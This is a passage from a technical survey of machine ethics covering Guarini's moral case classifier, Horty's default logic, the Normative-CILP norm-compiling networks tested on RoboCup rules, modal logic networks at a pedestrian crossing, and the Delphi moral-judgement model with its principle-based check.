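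Moral competence involves changing one's mind about cases as well as classifying them. One way to prompt such a change is to present two cases that differ in a single feature and ask whether that feature justifies treating them differently. Guarini (2006) concluded in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* that a network might classify non-trivial cases without moral principles but that reclassification was "more problematic". Wallach adds that the network could not give a rationale for its answers. Without one, it could not justify treating two cases differently or detect that it lacked a justification.

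Guarini's *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013) describes a later version, the Moral Case Classifier. Every case has an agent, an action and a person acted on, and most also have at least one motive or consequence. The vocabulary consists of Jack and Jill, killing and allowing to die, six motives and eight consequences. The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit, which should give 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

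It is a recurrent network that takes in a case one phrase at a time. After each phrase, the program copies the values of the hidden units to 24 "context" units and feeds them back in with the next phrase, so that "in self-defence" can affect the treatment of "Jill kills Jack". Training worked far better when the program supplied a target classification while the case was still coming in than when it waited until the end, which left some networks unable to learn the cases at all.

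Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. Some of what he taught it came from a disagreement about the ethics of abortion. In a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson (1971), you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Some people accept the premise but reject the conclusion, because they hold that disconnecting the violinist only allows him to die whereas abortion kills. Guarini took no side, but he trained the network to match this combination of views. It learned to classify allowing someone to die to be free of an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible.

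Four training cases of each kind were enough. The network gave the intended answer in all 33 test cases of each kind. This is real generalisation, though over new combinations of phrases it already knew, with Guarini himself deciding the correct answers. (Goel, Das and Chopra have since tried something similar on judgements from the public. Goel, Das and Chopra, in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, report 77% accuracy for a small network on data from the Moral Machine, an online collection of dilemmas about whom to save in a traffic accident.)

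### Looking inside the network

Bench-Capon's pensioner experiment had shown that correct answers do not prove that a network has a sound rationale. Guarini had no rulebook to compare his network with, but he could test features separately. Given only "Jill kills Jack", the network output "impermissible". When he replaced the action with a meaningless input and kept the freedom from an imposed burden, it output "permissible". Killing therefore seemed to count against an act and freedom from a burden in its favour, with killing weighing more when both were present.

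He then looked at the hidden units. Their 24 values for each case can be used as coordinates, which makes the 326 cases points in a 24-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these points spread most. Although the training data did not specify which cases were alike, all the permissible cases lay on one side along the first direction and all the impermissible ones on the other. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards the impermissible side. Self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way.

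One case was out of place. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes it as Jill killing Jack to be free of an imposed burden, with the result that she escapes nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. It stands for the abortion of a very difficult pregnancy after rape. The network classified it as impermissible, as intended, yet the case lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones. He measured closeness by the Mahalanobis distance,

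`D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))`

where x is the case, μ the average of a group of cases, and Σ a matrix recording how widely the group spreads in each direction. In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations between the case and the average. The choice of measure matters, because a widely scattered group will count an outsider as closer than a compact group would. Guarini does not insist on this measure.

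His explanation is that the network weighs the features twice. The considerations in favour of Jill outweigh the killing in the connections to the hidden units, but the killing outweighs them in the connections to the output. Each feature counts in the same direction both times, and only how much it counts changes.

### Contributory standards

Guarini calls a principle of this kind a contributory standard. "Killing is wrong", read as a total standard, makes every killing wrong whatever else is true. Read as a contributory standard, it makes killing count against an act, and other features may outweigh it. The competing views are easier to compare if we write the balance of reasons as a sum:

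`balance = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn`

Here each x is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if not, and its weight w is positive if the feature counts in favour of the act. On the strictest view, every weight is a fixed number. In Guarini's weaker version, the rest of the case can change the size of a weight but not its sign. For example, planning usually makes a killing worse, but in a just war, planning to stay within the laws of war may make it less bad. In Dancy's holism, the sign can change too.

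Guarini argues that the most extreme forms of holism cannot explain learning. If killing to escape a burden counted only as an indivisible whole, we could not explain why adding "killing" to a case reliably moves the verdict in one direction. And if features had no tendency outside the particular case, a learner would have to store every verdict separately and have nothing to apply to a new case.

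Dancy's own holism is more moderate. It holds that a feature counts for or against an act by default, but that the context can cancel or reverse this. Guarini argues against this version by comparing three cases. In each, a large man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, with many people trapped behind him. They can save themselves only by killing him in the first case, only by wounding him gravely in the second, and merely by asking him to make an effort in the third. The killing resembles the wounding much more than it resembles the request, even for someone who thinks all three permissible. This difference would be hard to explain if saving many lives cancelled the reason against killing, but it makes sense if that reason still counts and the lives saved outweigh it.

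The argument is persuasive about killing but does not show that every feature works this way. Guarini allows for features that count only under certain conditions. For example, a promise may bind only someone who can keep it. He requires the list of conditions to be "surveyable", meaning short enough for a person to reason with. In Bench-Capon's hospital benefit, distance counts in opposite directions for in-patients and out-patients. This condition can be written in one line, but his networks at first failed to learn it. Written rules can therefore capture at least some reversals of this kind, and networks do not necessarily learn them well.

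Contributory standards also suggest how someone might revise a verdict. Guarini imagines a person who condemns abortion after rape, accepts disconnecting the violinist, and is struck by how similar the two cases are. That person needs to find a relevant difference between the cases or change their mind, even though the two views do not contradict each other. To argue about the difference, people need to say which features count and in which direction. The network could supply the sense of similarity, but a second process would have to put the reasons into words and compare them. Guarini sketches this second process but does not build it into the Moral Case Classifier.

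### Horty's defaults

John Horty, a philosopher and logician, approached the dispute from the other end. Horty (2007), in *Reasons as Defaults*, models reasons with default rules and applies the model to Dancy's argument. A fact is a reason for a conclusion if a default links the two and is in force in the case. Defaults can have priorities, and a default can also take another one out of force. Dancy's borrowed book then needs three lines:

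`d1: borrowed ⇒ return_to_friend`
`d2: stolen_from_library ⇒ return_to_library`
`d3: stolen_from_library ⇒ Out(d1)`

If we know only that you borrowed the book from your friend, d1 is in force and the borrowing is a reason to return it to her. If we also know that she stole it, d3 takes d1 out of force. The borrowing is then no reason for anything, as Dancy says, and under d2 you should return the book to the library.

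If we had left out d3 and ranked d2 above d1 instead, the book would still go to the library, but d1 would remain in force and be overridden by a stronger default. You would therefore still have a reason to return the book to your friend, which is the description Dancy rejects. The defeaters of defeasible deontic logic also differ from d3. A defeater could also block an unrelated, unranked rule that required giving the book to your friend, whereas `Out(d1)` removes only the reason that came from borrowing.

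The three lines are general and do not change, yet the force of "borrowed" depends on the rest of the case. Holism is therefore compatible with written principles, and Dancy's inference from holism to the rejection of principles fails. The same method covers the case where the library changes its mind, because further defaults can stop d2 and d3 from applying. Horty also lets defaults set the priorities among other defaults, so the ranking of reasons may vary from case to case.

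A particularist can reply that a bad argument may have a true conclusion. Horty's logic works out what follows from a set of defaults, but someone else has to supply the set. The example succeeds because somebody had already thought of stolen books. Without d3 and d2, the engine would return the book to the thief, and nothing in its output would show that defaults were missing. Berker's two claims still stand as claims about length, meaning that no finite set of such defaults would ever be complete.

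The dispute also concerns what counts as the reason. For the drug that swaps colours, the natural default is "if an object looks red and the observer has taken the drug, conclude that it is blue". The reason is then the combination, while Dancy wanted to say that the red look itself had become a reason to believe the object is blue. This matters for a theory of reasons but does not affect which conclusions an inference engine derives.

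Particularists have their own difficulty with defaults. If any fact can be a reason in a suitable context, the colour of someone's shoelaces seems to be on a par with killing. Dancy's default reasons are meant to restore the difference between them. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from other reasons are implausible or fail to restore that difference. Vayrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that basing default reasons on what is normal gives particularism no special support, since generalists can also appeal to normality.

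### A stopgap or a permanent part

A designer who follows Horty would treat an exception detector as a substitute for defaults that nobody has written yet. When the detector admits a car that no written exception covers, people can look for the fact responsible and add an exception that suspends the prohibition. Some agents built since 2022 learn such exceptions from feedback. Over time, the detector should be needed less to judge exceptions, until it only has to recognise facts. A council could check this by counting how many new exceptions were needed per thousand cases.

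A designer who follows Dancy would expect that count never to approach zero and keep a detector that makes direct judgements. But particularism also weakens the case for the rule engine. If a reason for an act in one case can unpredictably become a reason against it in another, the written rule deserves no special trust in the cases the detector classifies as ordinary, and it is unclear why the rule should decide them.

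Guarini's position suggests keeping the detector and using written standards to examine it. If the detector bars a case that lies among cases it admits, like Jill's, that case would be a good one to send to a person. Guarini thinks features may have strong general tendencies with too many qualifications to list usefully, though he does not claim that his network shows this. A computer might still handle such a list. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) points out that the operating system Debian 4.0 had over 200 million lines of code, enough to fill about a thousand volumes. Nobody could read a moral code that long, but a rule engine could cite the few lines it used in a particular case, which a network's weights do not allow.

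Both designs are limited by the descriptions they receive. Guarini gives the example of a rape and an enslavement, which share no phrase in his kind of notation. Someone who has learned the concept of autonomy sees at once that both violate it. A network whose inputs have never included autonomy would need retraining on new descriptions of the cases, just as a rule engine would need a new term.

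## Norms compiled into a neural network, 2010–2026

Guarini trained a network that contained no rules and then looked inside it for standards. Researchers in Turin, Luxembourg and London instead began with written norms, including their exceptions, and calculated the weights of a neural network that would give the same answers as the norms before any training. Training on examples could then add norms and exceptions that nobody had written down. The network has no separate rule engine, so it is a unified system in Hilario's sense. *Learning and Reasoning about Norms using Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues, 2012) gives the main account of the method, called Normative-CILP.

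### Input/output logic

The group writes norms in input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000. A norm is a pair (a, x), meaning that if a holds, x ought to be the case. The input is the current situation, and the output is everything that ought to be the case in it.

Input/output logic keeps facts and obligations apart. In classical logic every statement follows from itself, but in input/output logic a fact in the input appears in the output only if some norm makes it obligatory. If there is a dog in the cottage, it does not follow that there ought to be one. If the input includes a dog and the output requires that there be none, somebody has violated a norm. The input/output pairs that represent norms have no truth values, because many philosophers hold that a norm can be obeyed or broken but that it is meaningless to call it true or false.

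Boella and his co-authors chose the logic because a simple neural network has the same layout, with input units at one end and output units at the other.

### From rules to weights

CILP (Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming) is a method that Artur d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha published in 1999. It turns a logic program into a network with one hidden layer and one hidden neuron per rule. The weights must ensure that a hidden neuron fires only if all the positive conditions of its rule are true and all the negated ones are false, and that an output neuron fires if at least one of the hidden neurons that support it fires.

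In CILP, the outputs feed back into the inputs, so one rule's conclusion can trigger another rule. Normative-CILP can leave these connections out, because a duty to do something does not mean that anyone has done it. The translation has five steps:

1. Split each rule with an "or" in its condition into separate rules, and each rule with several duties into one rule per duty.
2. Give every negative duty a name of its own. "Not b" becomes b′, because an output neuron can stand only for a positive statement.
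3. Let each permission outrank any rule that forbids the same act.
4. Write every priority into the weaker rule, using negation as failure. Then drop the permissions, since the network treats whatever it does not forbid as permitted.
5. Create an input neuron for each condition, a hidden neuron for each rule and an output neuron for each duty. Connect a condition to its rule with a positive weight, or with a negative weight if it stands behind a `not`.

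Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues (2011), in *Neural Symbolic Architecture for Normative Agents*, illustrate exceptions with a fire alarm. People should leave it alone, but someone who sees a fire should set it off. Let a mean that a person is near the alarm, b that they leave it alone and c that they see a fire:

`R1: (a, O(b))`
`R2: (a ∧ c, O(¬b))`
`R2 > R1`

Without the priority, a person near the alarm who sees a fire would have a duty to leave it alone and a duty not to. The fourth step replaces R1 with

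`R1′: (a ∧ not c, O(b))`

We can check the result with step neurons, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. An input is 1 if its condition is known to hold and 0 otherwise. The neuron for R1′ fires when a − c > 0.5, and the neuron for R2 fires when a + c > 1.5.

| Situation | a | c | a − c | a + c | Resulting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the alarm, sees no fire | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Leave it alone |
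| Near the alarm, sees a fire | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Set it off |
| Elsewhere, sees a fire | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | None |
| Elsewhere, sees no fire | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The negative weight on c implements negation as failure. An unreported fire adds nothing to the sum, so the ordinary duty still applies. The group's own networks use smooth neurons instead of steps because backpropagation has to calculate how much the output changes when a weight changes slightly.

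### An exception with two conditions

The fire alarm has an exception with a single condition. Many exceptions have more, including one in the group's main test case, the rules of the robot football competition RoboCup. Players may not use their hands, except for a goalkeeper inside its own area:

`R4: (always, O(¬use_hands))`
`R5: (goalkeeper ∧ inside_own_area, P(use_hands))`

The permission in R5 outranks R4. The published recipe for priorities, which turned the park's r2 > r1 into "not Emergency", adds the absence of each extra condition separately:

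`R4′: (not goalkeeper ∧ not inside_own_area, O(¬use_hands))`

This is wrong. If a goalkeeper runs out to the halfway line, R5 does not permit it to use its hands there, but R4′ does not apply either, because it is still a goalkeeper. No rule forbids it to use its hands, so the network treats this as permitted. The same happens with a defender in its own area.

Besold and colleagues list 26 rules for the robots, in which the consequences for collisions are worse. One rule forbids a robot to run into an opponent. A stronger rule requires it to run into an opponent that is close and shooting. The encoding adds the condition "not close to an opponent" to the ban, so the ban lapses whenever a robot is near enough to hit one, and the collision is then allowed unless another rule forbids it.

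Both papers state, without a proof, that writing priorities into the rules leaves the program's answers unchanged. On the usual understanding of a priority, this holds for exceptions that add one condition and fails for those that add two or more. The correct version of R4 forbids hands unless both conditions hold, which takes two rules:

`R4a: (not goalkeeper, O(¬use_hands))`
`R4b: (not inside_own_area, O(¬use_hands))`

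A single neuron could also represent a rule with condition a and an exception that requires both c and d. The encoding corresponds to a neuron that fires when a − c − d > 0.5, so either c or d alone blocks the rule. If the neuron instead fires when 2a − c − d > 0.5, both must hold to block it, so the fault is in the translation rather than in what networks can represent.

The group's first version, from 2010, did not have this fault. In it, Boella and colleagues had the stronger rule's hidden neuron suppress the weaker rule's output through a negative connection, as in the park network. That neuron fires only when all the stronger rule's conditions hold, so a goalkeeper at the halfway line would still be under the ban. But the connection acts on the duty itself, whichever rule supports it. A separate norm that imposes the same duty for another reason could therefore also lose its effect,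 even if nobody had ranked it below the exception.

That version could also track violations, which the priority for contrary-to-duty rules otherwise erases. For each norm, the programmer can add a rule that outputs a violation marker. If a cottage ought to have no fence, but any fence ought to be white, then a brown fence produces two markers, one for the fence and one for its colour.

### The RoboCup experiments

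Boella and his co-authors took the 2007 rules for humanoid robots, reduced the teams to two players and added instructions from an imaginary coach, such as passing the ball when an opponent approaches. This gave them 29 rules. In these tests, the networks received a list of facts about a situation and returned the robot's duties, rather than playing football.

In the first experiment, the group compiled 20 of the 29 rules into a network and trained it on examples that also reflected the other nine. For comparison, they trained a network of the same size that started with random weights and had to learn all the rules from examples. In a second experiment, they compiled more and more of the rules. They counted how many cases a network got entirely right and how many individual duties it got right.

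| Network | Cases entirely right | Individual duties right |
|---|---|---|
| No rules compiled | 5.13% | 45.25% |
| 20 of 29 rules compiled | 5.38% | 49.19% |
| Best result with more rules compiled | 91.18% | 98.01% |

The first measure, the share of fully correct cases, is strict. Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues point out in *Embedding Normative Reasoning into Neural Symbolic Systems* that a single mistake among the networks' 16 outputs spoils a case. Even so, both networks in the first experiment failed. Compiling 20 correct rules raised the share of fully correct cases by only a quarter of a percentage point, or one case in 400. The group reports neither the number of test cases nor the variation between runs, so the difference could easily be chance. Accuracy on individual duties rose more, by four points, but the network still got about half of them wrong, which makes it useless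 for a robot.

A comparison with the same network before training would have been more informative. It would have shown whether the network learned anything about the nine missing rules from the examples, or whether training mainly damaged the 20 rules it already had.

The peak figure of 91.18% is hard to interpret because the accounts differ. In the 2012 version, the group starts with 20 of 29 rules and adds two at a time. Besold and colleagues report the same percentages for a list of 26 rules and explain that the last run began with all 26. That left no rules for making new test cases, so they measured that run on its training examples. If the peak came from that run, it measures how well a network reproduces rules it was given. It should then have been 100%, since by the group's soundness result a compiled network computes its rules exactly, so either training introduced errors or the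 examples disagreed with the compiled rules, as they might for exceptions with two conditions.

The two measures together indicate that when the network failed, it tended to get several duties wrong at once. With 16 outputs, an error rate of 1.99% per duty is about 0.32 wrong duties per case. These errors all fall in the 8.82% of cases that were not entirely right, so those cases averaged about 3.6 wrong duties each.

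### Learning a missing priority

In the third experiment, the most interesting one for exceptions, the group compiled a duty and its contrary-to-duty rule but left out the priority between them. When the robot could no longer avoid a collision, it therefore had both a duty not to collide and a duty to minimize the impact. The network was supposed to learn in training to drop the first duty in such cases, learning the exception by storing the new priority in its weights.

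The fire alarm shows how it can work. Suppose someone compiles R1 without the priority and gives c a connection of weight zero, so that the neuron fires when 1·a + 0·c > 0.5. Suppose each mistake changes the weight of every active input by 0.5. (Backpropagation makes smaller changes in the same direction.) The first example is a person near the alarm who sees a fire. The neuron fires when it should not, so both weights fall by 0.5, to 0.5 and −0.5. The second example is a person near the alarm who sees no fire. The sum is 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold, so the neuron wrongly does not fire and the weight of a rises back to 1. The neuron now fires when a − 0.5c > 0.5, which gives the correct output in both cases.

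After the first example, the neuron handled the exception correctly but no longer applied the rule. A test with only cases of people who see fires would not have detected this.

The group trained the networks on both ordinary situations and violations, but tested the learned priorities only on situations in which the contrary-to-duty rule applied. The networks were right in 95% of these for minimizing an impact, 93% for ending contact with an opponent and 87% for the rule about hands. The untrained networks produced both duties by design, so the trained ones had clearly learned something. It is unknown whether they still produced the ban on collisions in ordinary play, because a network that had lost the ban would have done just as well on this test. Besold and colleagues add that the duty to minimize the impact appeared only in the right situation, but this does not show whether the ban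 still appeared when it should.

The two papers also describe the third case differently. The 2012 paper describes it as a robot touching the ball with its hands when it should not, while the 2017 paper describes it as the goalkeeper's permission, which is an exception and not a contrary-to-duty rule.

### Reading the rules back out

Each hidden neuron in an untrained Normative-CILP network stands for a known rule, so anyone can read the network. The soundness result applies to the network in this state. Training changes the weights, and a neuron that first represented the ban on collisions may no longer represent it afterward.

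In the 2011 design for normative agents, a program would therefore extract rules from the trained network, add them to the written norms and compile the improved set into a new network. Boella and his co-authors left the extraction to future work. They could count how often their networks had applied a missing priority correctly, but without extraction they could not show the priority itself as a rule.

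*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) traces attempts to extract rules from neural networks back to the late 1980s. It objects that they all train a network first and approximate it with rules afterwards, so the rules don't fully match the network. This may help explain why extraction is hard. The paper proposes networks that people can read exactly as logical formulas if every neuron meets a certain condition. When some neurons don't meet it, the paper measures how far the formula departs from the network.

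In *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, Baugh, Perreault and Baugh (2025) study networks that, like those of Normative-CILP, are built from a layer of "ands" and a layer of "ors". Extracting rules from such a network involves replacing its continuous weights with a few fixed values, which lowers accuracy. They find that part of this drop in accuracy comes from neurons that encode several rules at once.

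A neuron that fires when 2a − c − d > 0.5 represents "a, unless both c and d". A program that keeps only the sign of each weight would translate it as "a, and not c, and not d", the same mistake as in the published encoding of the goalkeeper rule. Baugh and colleagues split such neurons into smaller ones, here "a and not c" and "a and not d". In their classification experiments, this brought the accuracy of the extracted rules closer to that of the original networks, but did not match it.

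### The case for learning norms

Besold and colleagues defend learned norms with an argument about uncertainty. A probabilistic model needs a fixed list of propositions and the dependencies among them, and it assumes that these dependencies stay constant. But norms change when legislators amend them or when judges and referees reinterpret them. Suppose a referee starts to punish robots for kicking the ball backwards. A robot unaware of the change does not know which norms are in force, though it may judge the ball's position and the chance of a goal correctly. A network can learn the new norm from the punished kicks, so its builders do not need a complete description of the field, which Besold and colleagues consider very often too expensive or infeasible.

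*Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) offers a different argument for the last point. Language models have done much better on tests of common sense than any logical formalization of it, so common sense seems easier to learn from data than to write down. The RoboCup experiments do not test this, because their examples came from written rules.

The argument is convincing for a referee's unstated habits but weaker for the coach's instructions, since whoever hears a new instruction can write it down as a rule and compile the network again. Normative-CILP also shares some of the assumptions that Besold and colleagues criticize in probabilistic models. If it is trained on examples from before a change in the norms, it learns the old norms. Its list of propositions is also fixed, because the network has input neurons only for the conditions in its original rules.

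The network cannot learn an exception that its inputs do not describe, as with autonomy in Guarini's example. If "falling" is not an input, the network cannot learn to excuse a handball by a robot that is falling over. Besold and colleagues leave the problem of unknown relevant propositions to future work.

### One written rule at a pedestrian crossing

A more recent method uses a written rule during training instead of before it. *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (Sulc and Naddour, 2025) starts from modal logic, which evaluates statements over a set of possible situations. An "accessibility relation" determines which situations matter from a given starting point. In the deontic version, these are the situations an agent may lawfully move into. Something is obligatory (□) if it holds after every permitted move, and permitted (◇) if it holds after at least one. Older networks for modal logic needed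 someone to supply the relation, but this network learns it as numbers between 0 and 1.

Sulc (2026), in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, explains the training with a car at a red light. The network initially rates waiting as permitted to degree 1, driving off after the light turns green to 0.9 and driving through on red to 0.6. The written rule is □(red → ¬move), meaning that every permitted next situation must be one in which the car does not move on red. Its truth value is

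`□φ = min (1 − A + φ)`

where A is the degree to which a move is permitted and φ is 1 if the resulting situation obeys the rule and 0 if not. The three terms are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.4, so the rule holds only to degree 0.4. The shortfall of 0.6 serves as the error for training. Reducing it lowers the permission to drive through on red from 0.6 to about 0.03 and leaves the permission to drive on green alone.

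Sulc then simulated a crossing with a hidden norm. Drivers may enter only on green, with no emergency vehicle present and no pedestrian closer than 3 metres, and must not stop on the crosswalk. The network learned from demonstrations by 300 law-abiding drivers. Pedestrians crossed only on red in these demonstrations, so they included no green light with a pedestrian nearby. About 81 of the 216 situations in which a driver had a move to make never occurred in the demonstrations.

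Sulc added one written rule, that a car must never be on the crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it. The rule covers a pedestrian at distance zero but not one a metre or two away. A second requirement, seriality, ensures that the driver has at least one permitted move in every situation. Sulc tested the result on 2,000 new drivers, half of whom broke the hidden norm, and compared it with simpler methods. The table gives averages over five runs.

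| Method | Violations flagged, pedestrian on crosswalk | Violations flagged, pedestrian at 1–2 m | Lawful waits wrongly flagged | Lawful drivers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit only moves seen in the demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Network trained on demonstrations only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| The same network, with the rule applied afterwards | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
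| Modal network with rule and seriality | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

The network trained only on demonstrations never flagged a car for driving at a pedestrian when the car had a green light. It had learned that green means go, and no example had contradicted this. Applying the written rule corrected the error, whether Sulc did so during training or afterwards.

The modal network's advantage was in cases close to those the rule covered. It computes permissions from features such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian, so lowering the permission at distance zero also lowered it at slightly greater distances. At one metre it fell to about 0.5, the threshold for flagging a move. The network extended a written exception to some cases that the rule's author had left out, but unreliably. It missed 71% of the violations at one to two metres, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points between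 runs.

Seriality, the requirement that at least one action always be permitted, helped more. With a pedestrian on the crosswalk, the rule forbids driving on, so waiting must be permitted, although no driver had ever waited at a green light. The modal network derived this permission in most cases. When Sulc instead applied the rule afterwards as a filter, the driver had no permitted action left, and the method wrongly flagged everyone who waited.

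However, using the rule only as a training target did not reliably enforce it. When Sulc added seriality to the training error, the network satisfied seriality in three of five runs by permitting the forbidden move again. He therefore multiplied the learned permission by zero wherever the rule forbade a move. This fixed multiplication guarantees that no car may drive at a pedestrian on the crosswalk. As with Normative-CILP, training could override a rule stored only in trainable weights.

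Sulc describes his case studies as illustrations, not benchmarks, and notes that, close to the demonstrations, a simple list of observed moves does as well as any of the networks. He also warns that the training error does not reveal when a written rule is wrong or incomplete. People can inspect the learned permissions one by one, which they cannot usefully do with the weights of a trained Normative-CILP network. But a high permission value can mean either that the rule and the examples support a move or that the move was never tested against them.

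## Delphi and its check by written moral principles, 2021–2025

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put Delphi online in October 2021. Delphi takes almost any short English description of an act and returns a moral judgement, whereas Guarini's network used fewer than twenty phrases and the RoboCup networks used only the conditions named in their rules. Delphi judges acts directly, without a rule engine, and learned its exceptions from examples.

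### Learning from 1.7 million judgements

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, took a language model, a neural network already trained on large amounts of text, and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank. This collection pairs about 1.7 million descriptions with judgements by paid online crowdworkers. Nearly nine in ten of the pairs derive from an earlier dataset of 292,000 rules of thumb, for example that running the blender at 5 a.m. is rude. The team multiplied the rules by adding context, rephrasing statements as questions and reversing judgements, so the number of independent opinions is far smaller than 1.7 million.

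For each description, Delphi outputs one of three classes (good, bad or discretionary) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". Crowdworkers found 92.8% of its phrases plausible for situations outside its training data. On open questions, its class matched the recorded class 80.4% of the time, and in most of its mistakes it confused "good" with "discretionary". Merging those two classes raised the match rate to 93.5%.

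### Exceptions from context

Delphi's output for mowing the lawn late at night is "it's rude". Adding "if you live in the middle of nowhere" changes the output to "it's okay". Delphi behaves here like a default rule with an exception, though nobody wrote either into the program.

To measure this ability, the team wrote 259 situations, starting from simple acts and adding or changing context. Delphi was right about 88.7% of them. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, was right about 72.6% when its prompt included 30 solved examples, which gives Delphi's reported advantage of 16.1 percentage points. (GPT-3 did slightly better with only three examples, at 75.4%.)

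A later article by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, reports a finer measure of how Delphi responds to context. When context shifted people's judgement of an act, Delphi's output always shifted in the same direction, but it matched both the direction and the size of their shift only 74.5% of the time. The network can therefore shift in the right direction and still miss an exception, for example by downgrading an act from good to discretionary when people now consider it wrong.

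Delphi scored 92.8% on the Norm Bank, against 79.5% for GPT-4. This comparison and the one with GPT-3 are now dated, and researchers have since tested later language models directly on exceptions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, also warn that matching human judgements on carefully curated scenarios may not be an adequate test of that competence.

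A result about the training data is likely to last longer. Jiang and colleagues trained a smaller model on acts without context and compared it with the same model trained on a mixture that included acts in context. Accuracy was 89.7% with the mixture and 87.1% with the acts without context, though the mixture was only about one seventh as large. The kind of case mattered more than the number of cases, as it had with Bench-Capon's hospital benefit.

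Delphi also made exceptions that almost no one would accept. It classified genocide as wrong but genocide "if it creates jobs" as okay. Jiang and colleagues attribute such errors to innocuous phrases that usually accompany good acts. In other errors, the classification changed with wording that had no moral significance. Delphi classified practising the drums as okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and torturing a cat as cruel "in secret" but okay "if others don't see it".

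It is sometimes unclear whether Delphi responded to an act or to the words describing it. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) tested it on the trolley problem, in which a runaway streetcar will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Delphi's output was "it's ok" for pulling a switch and "it's not ok" for pushing a man onto the tracks. Many people draw the same distinction, but the study suggests that Delphi may have drawn it without a sound rationale, by reacting to the more violent wording of "push him".

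### Written principles as a check on the network

In Delphi-Hybrid, Jiang and colleagues reversed the usual roles of the network and the written rules. The network judges the case, and written principles help to catch exceptions it should not have made. The researchers took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 he proposed looking for patterns in many people's moral judgements, and in 1971 he added that principles of justice should also correct those judgements.

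The principles come from another philosopher, Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the "common morality" that thoughtful people use without stating it. His ten rules include bans on killing, causing pain and deceiving. Jiang and colleagues do not endorse his theory and point out that other rules would fit the system equally well. Delphi-Hybrid works in four steps:

1. **Splitting and paraphrasing.** A parser divides "shooting a bear to save your child" into "shooting a bear" and "save your child". GPT-3 writes paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear", and a filter removes those that differ in meaning.
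2. **Collecting judgements.** Delphi classifies the event, its paraphrases and its parts as positive, neutral or negative. Separately, a neural network called COMET generates commonsense inferences, for example that the shooter wanted protection and needed a gun. A program counts the words in them that bear on each principle, and written rules turn the counts into further judgements. One rule makes a killing neutral if the inferences point more strongly to protecting life than to killing.
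3. **Linking them.** Each judgement becomes a node in a "moral constraint graph". Two nodes can stand in a relation of identity (they express the same moral concept, so they should agree), entailment (one implies the other) or contradiction (they are fundamentally in tension). The program draws a line between two nodes if their judgements violate the relation.
4. **Resolving the conflicts.** The program decides which nodes to keep, and the majority among them gives the final judgement.

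The fourth step is a maximum satisfiability problem. In such a problem, a list of conditions may be impossible to satisfy together, and the task is to satisfy as many as possible, with some counting for more than others. The program solves

`maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ`

Here xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps node i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the node's weight. The second sum counts the conflicting pairs in which the program drops at least one node.

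### A four-node example

Suppose the event is genocide that creates jobs. The weights, the conflicts, and the judgements of nodes B and D in this example are invented.

| Node | Source | Judgement | Invented weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delphi on the whole event | Acceptable | 2 |
| B | Delphi on a paraphrase | Wrong | 2 |
| C | Delphi on "performing genocide" | Wrong | 1 |
| D | Written rule against killing | Wrong | 1 |

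Node A conflicts with each of the others. Keeping all four nodes scores 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, with no points for the pairs. Dropping A loses 2 points but gains 1 for each of the three conflicts it resolves, for a total of 4 + 3 = 7. Keeping only A scores 2 + 3 = 5. No other choice scores more than 6, so the program drops A, and the three remaining nodes all label the act as wrong.

In general, dropping a node raises the score only if the number of kept nodes it conflicts with is greater than its weight. Jiang and colleagues gave a weight of 3 to Delphi's judgements of the event and its paraphrases, and a weight of 1 to its judgements of the parts and to the written rules. A conflict with a single rule is therefore not enough to remove Delphi's judgement of the event.

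Delphi's judgements can outweigh even three rules. If Delphi finds both the event and a paraphrase acceptable, three rule nodes find the event wrong, and every rule node conflicts with both of Delphi's, then dropping the rules scores 6 + 6 = 12, while dropping Delphi's two judgements scores 3 + 6 = 9. The program therefore accepts the act. The principles act as votes and do not guarantee the outcome, as Sulc's fixed multiplication does.

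The number of votes also depends on how the team programmed the principles, because they implemented some in several ways, each with its own node. In their published example, Delphi classified "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, but three principles produced six negative nodes, and the final judgement was negative.

### A gain on hard cases and a loss on ordinary ones

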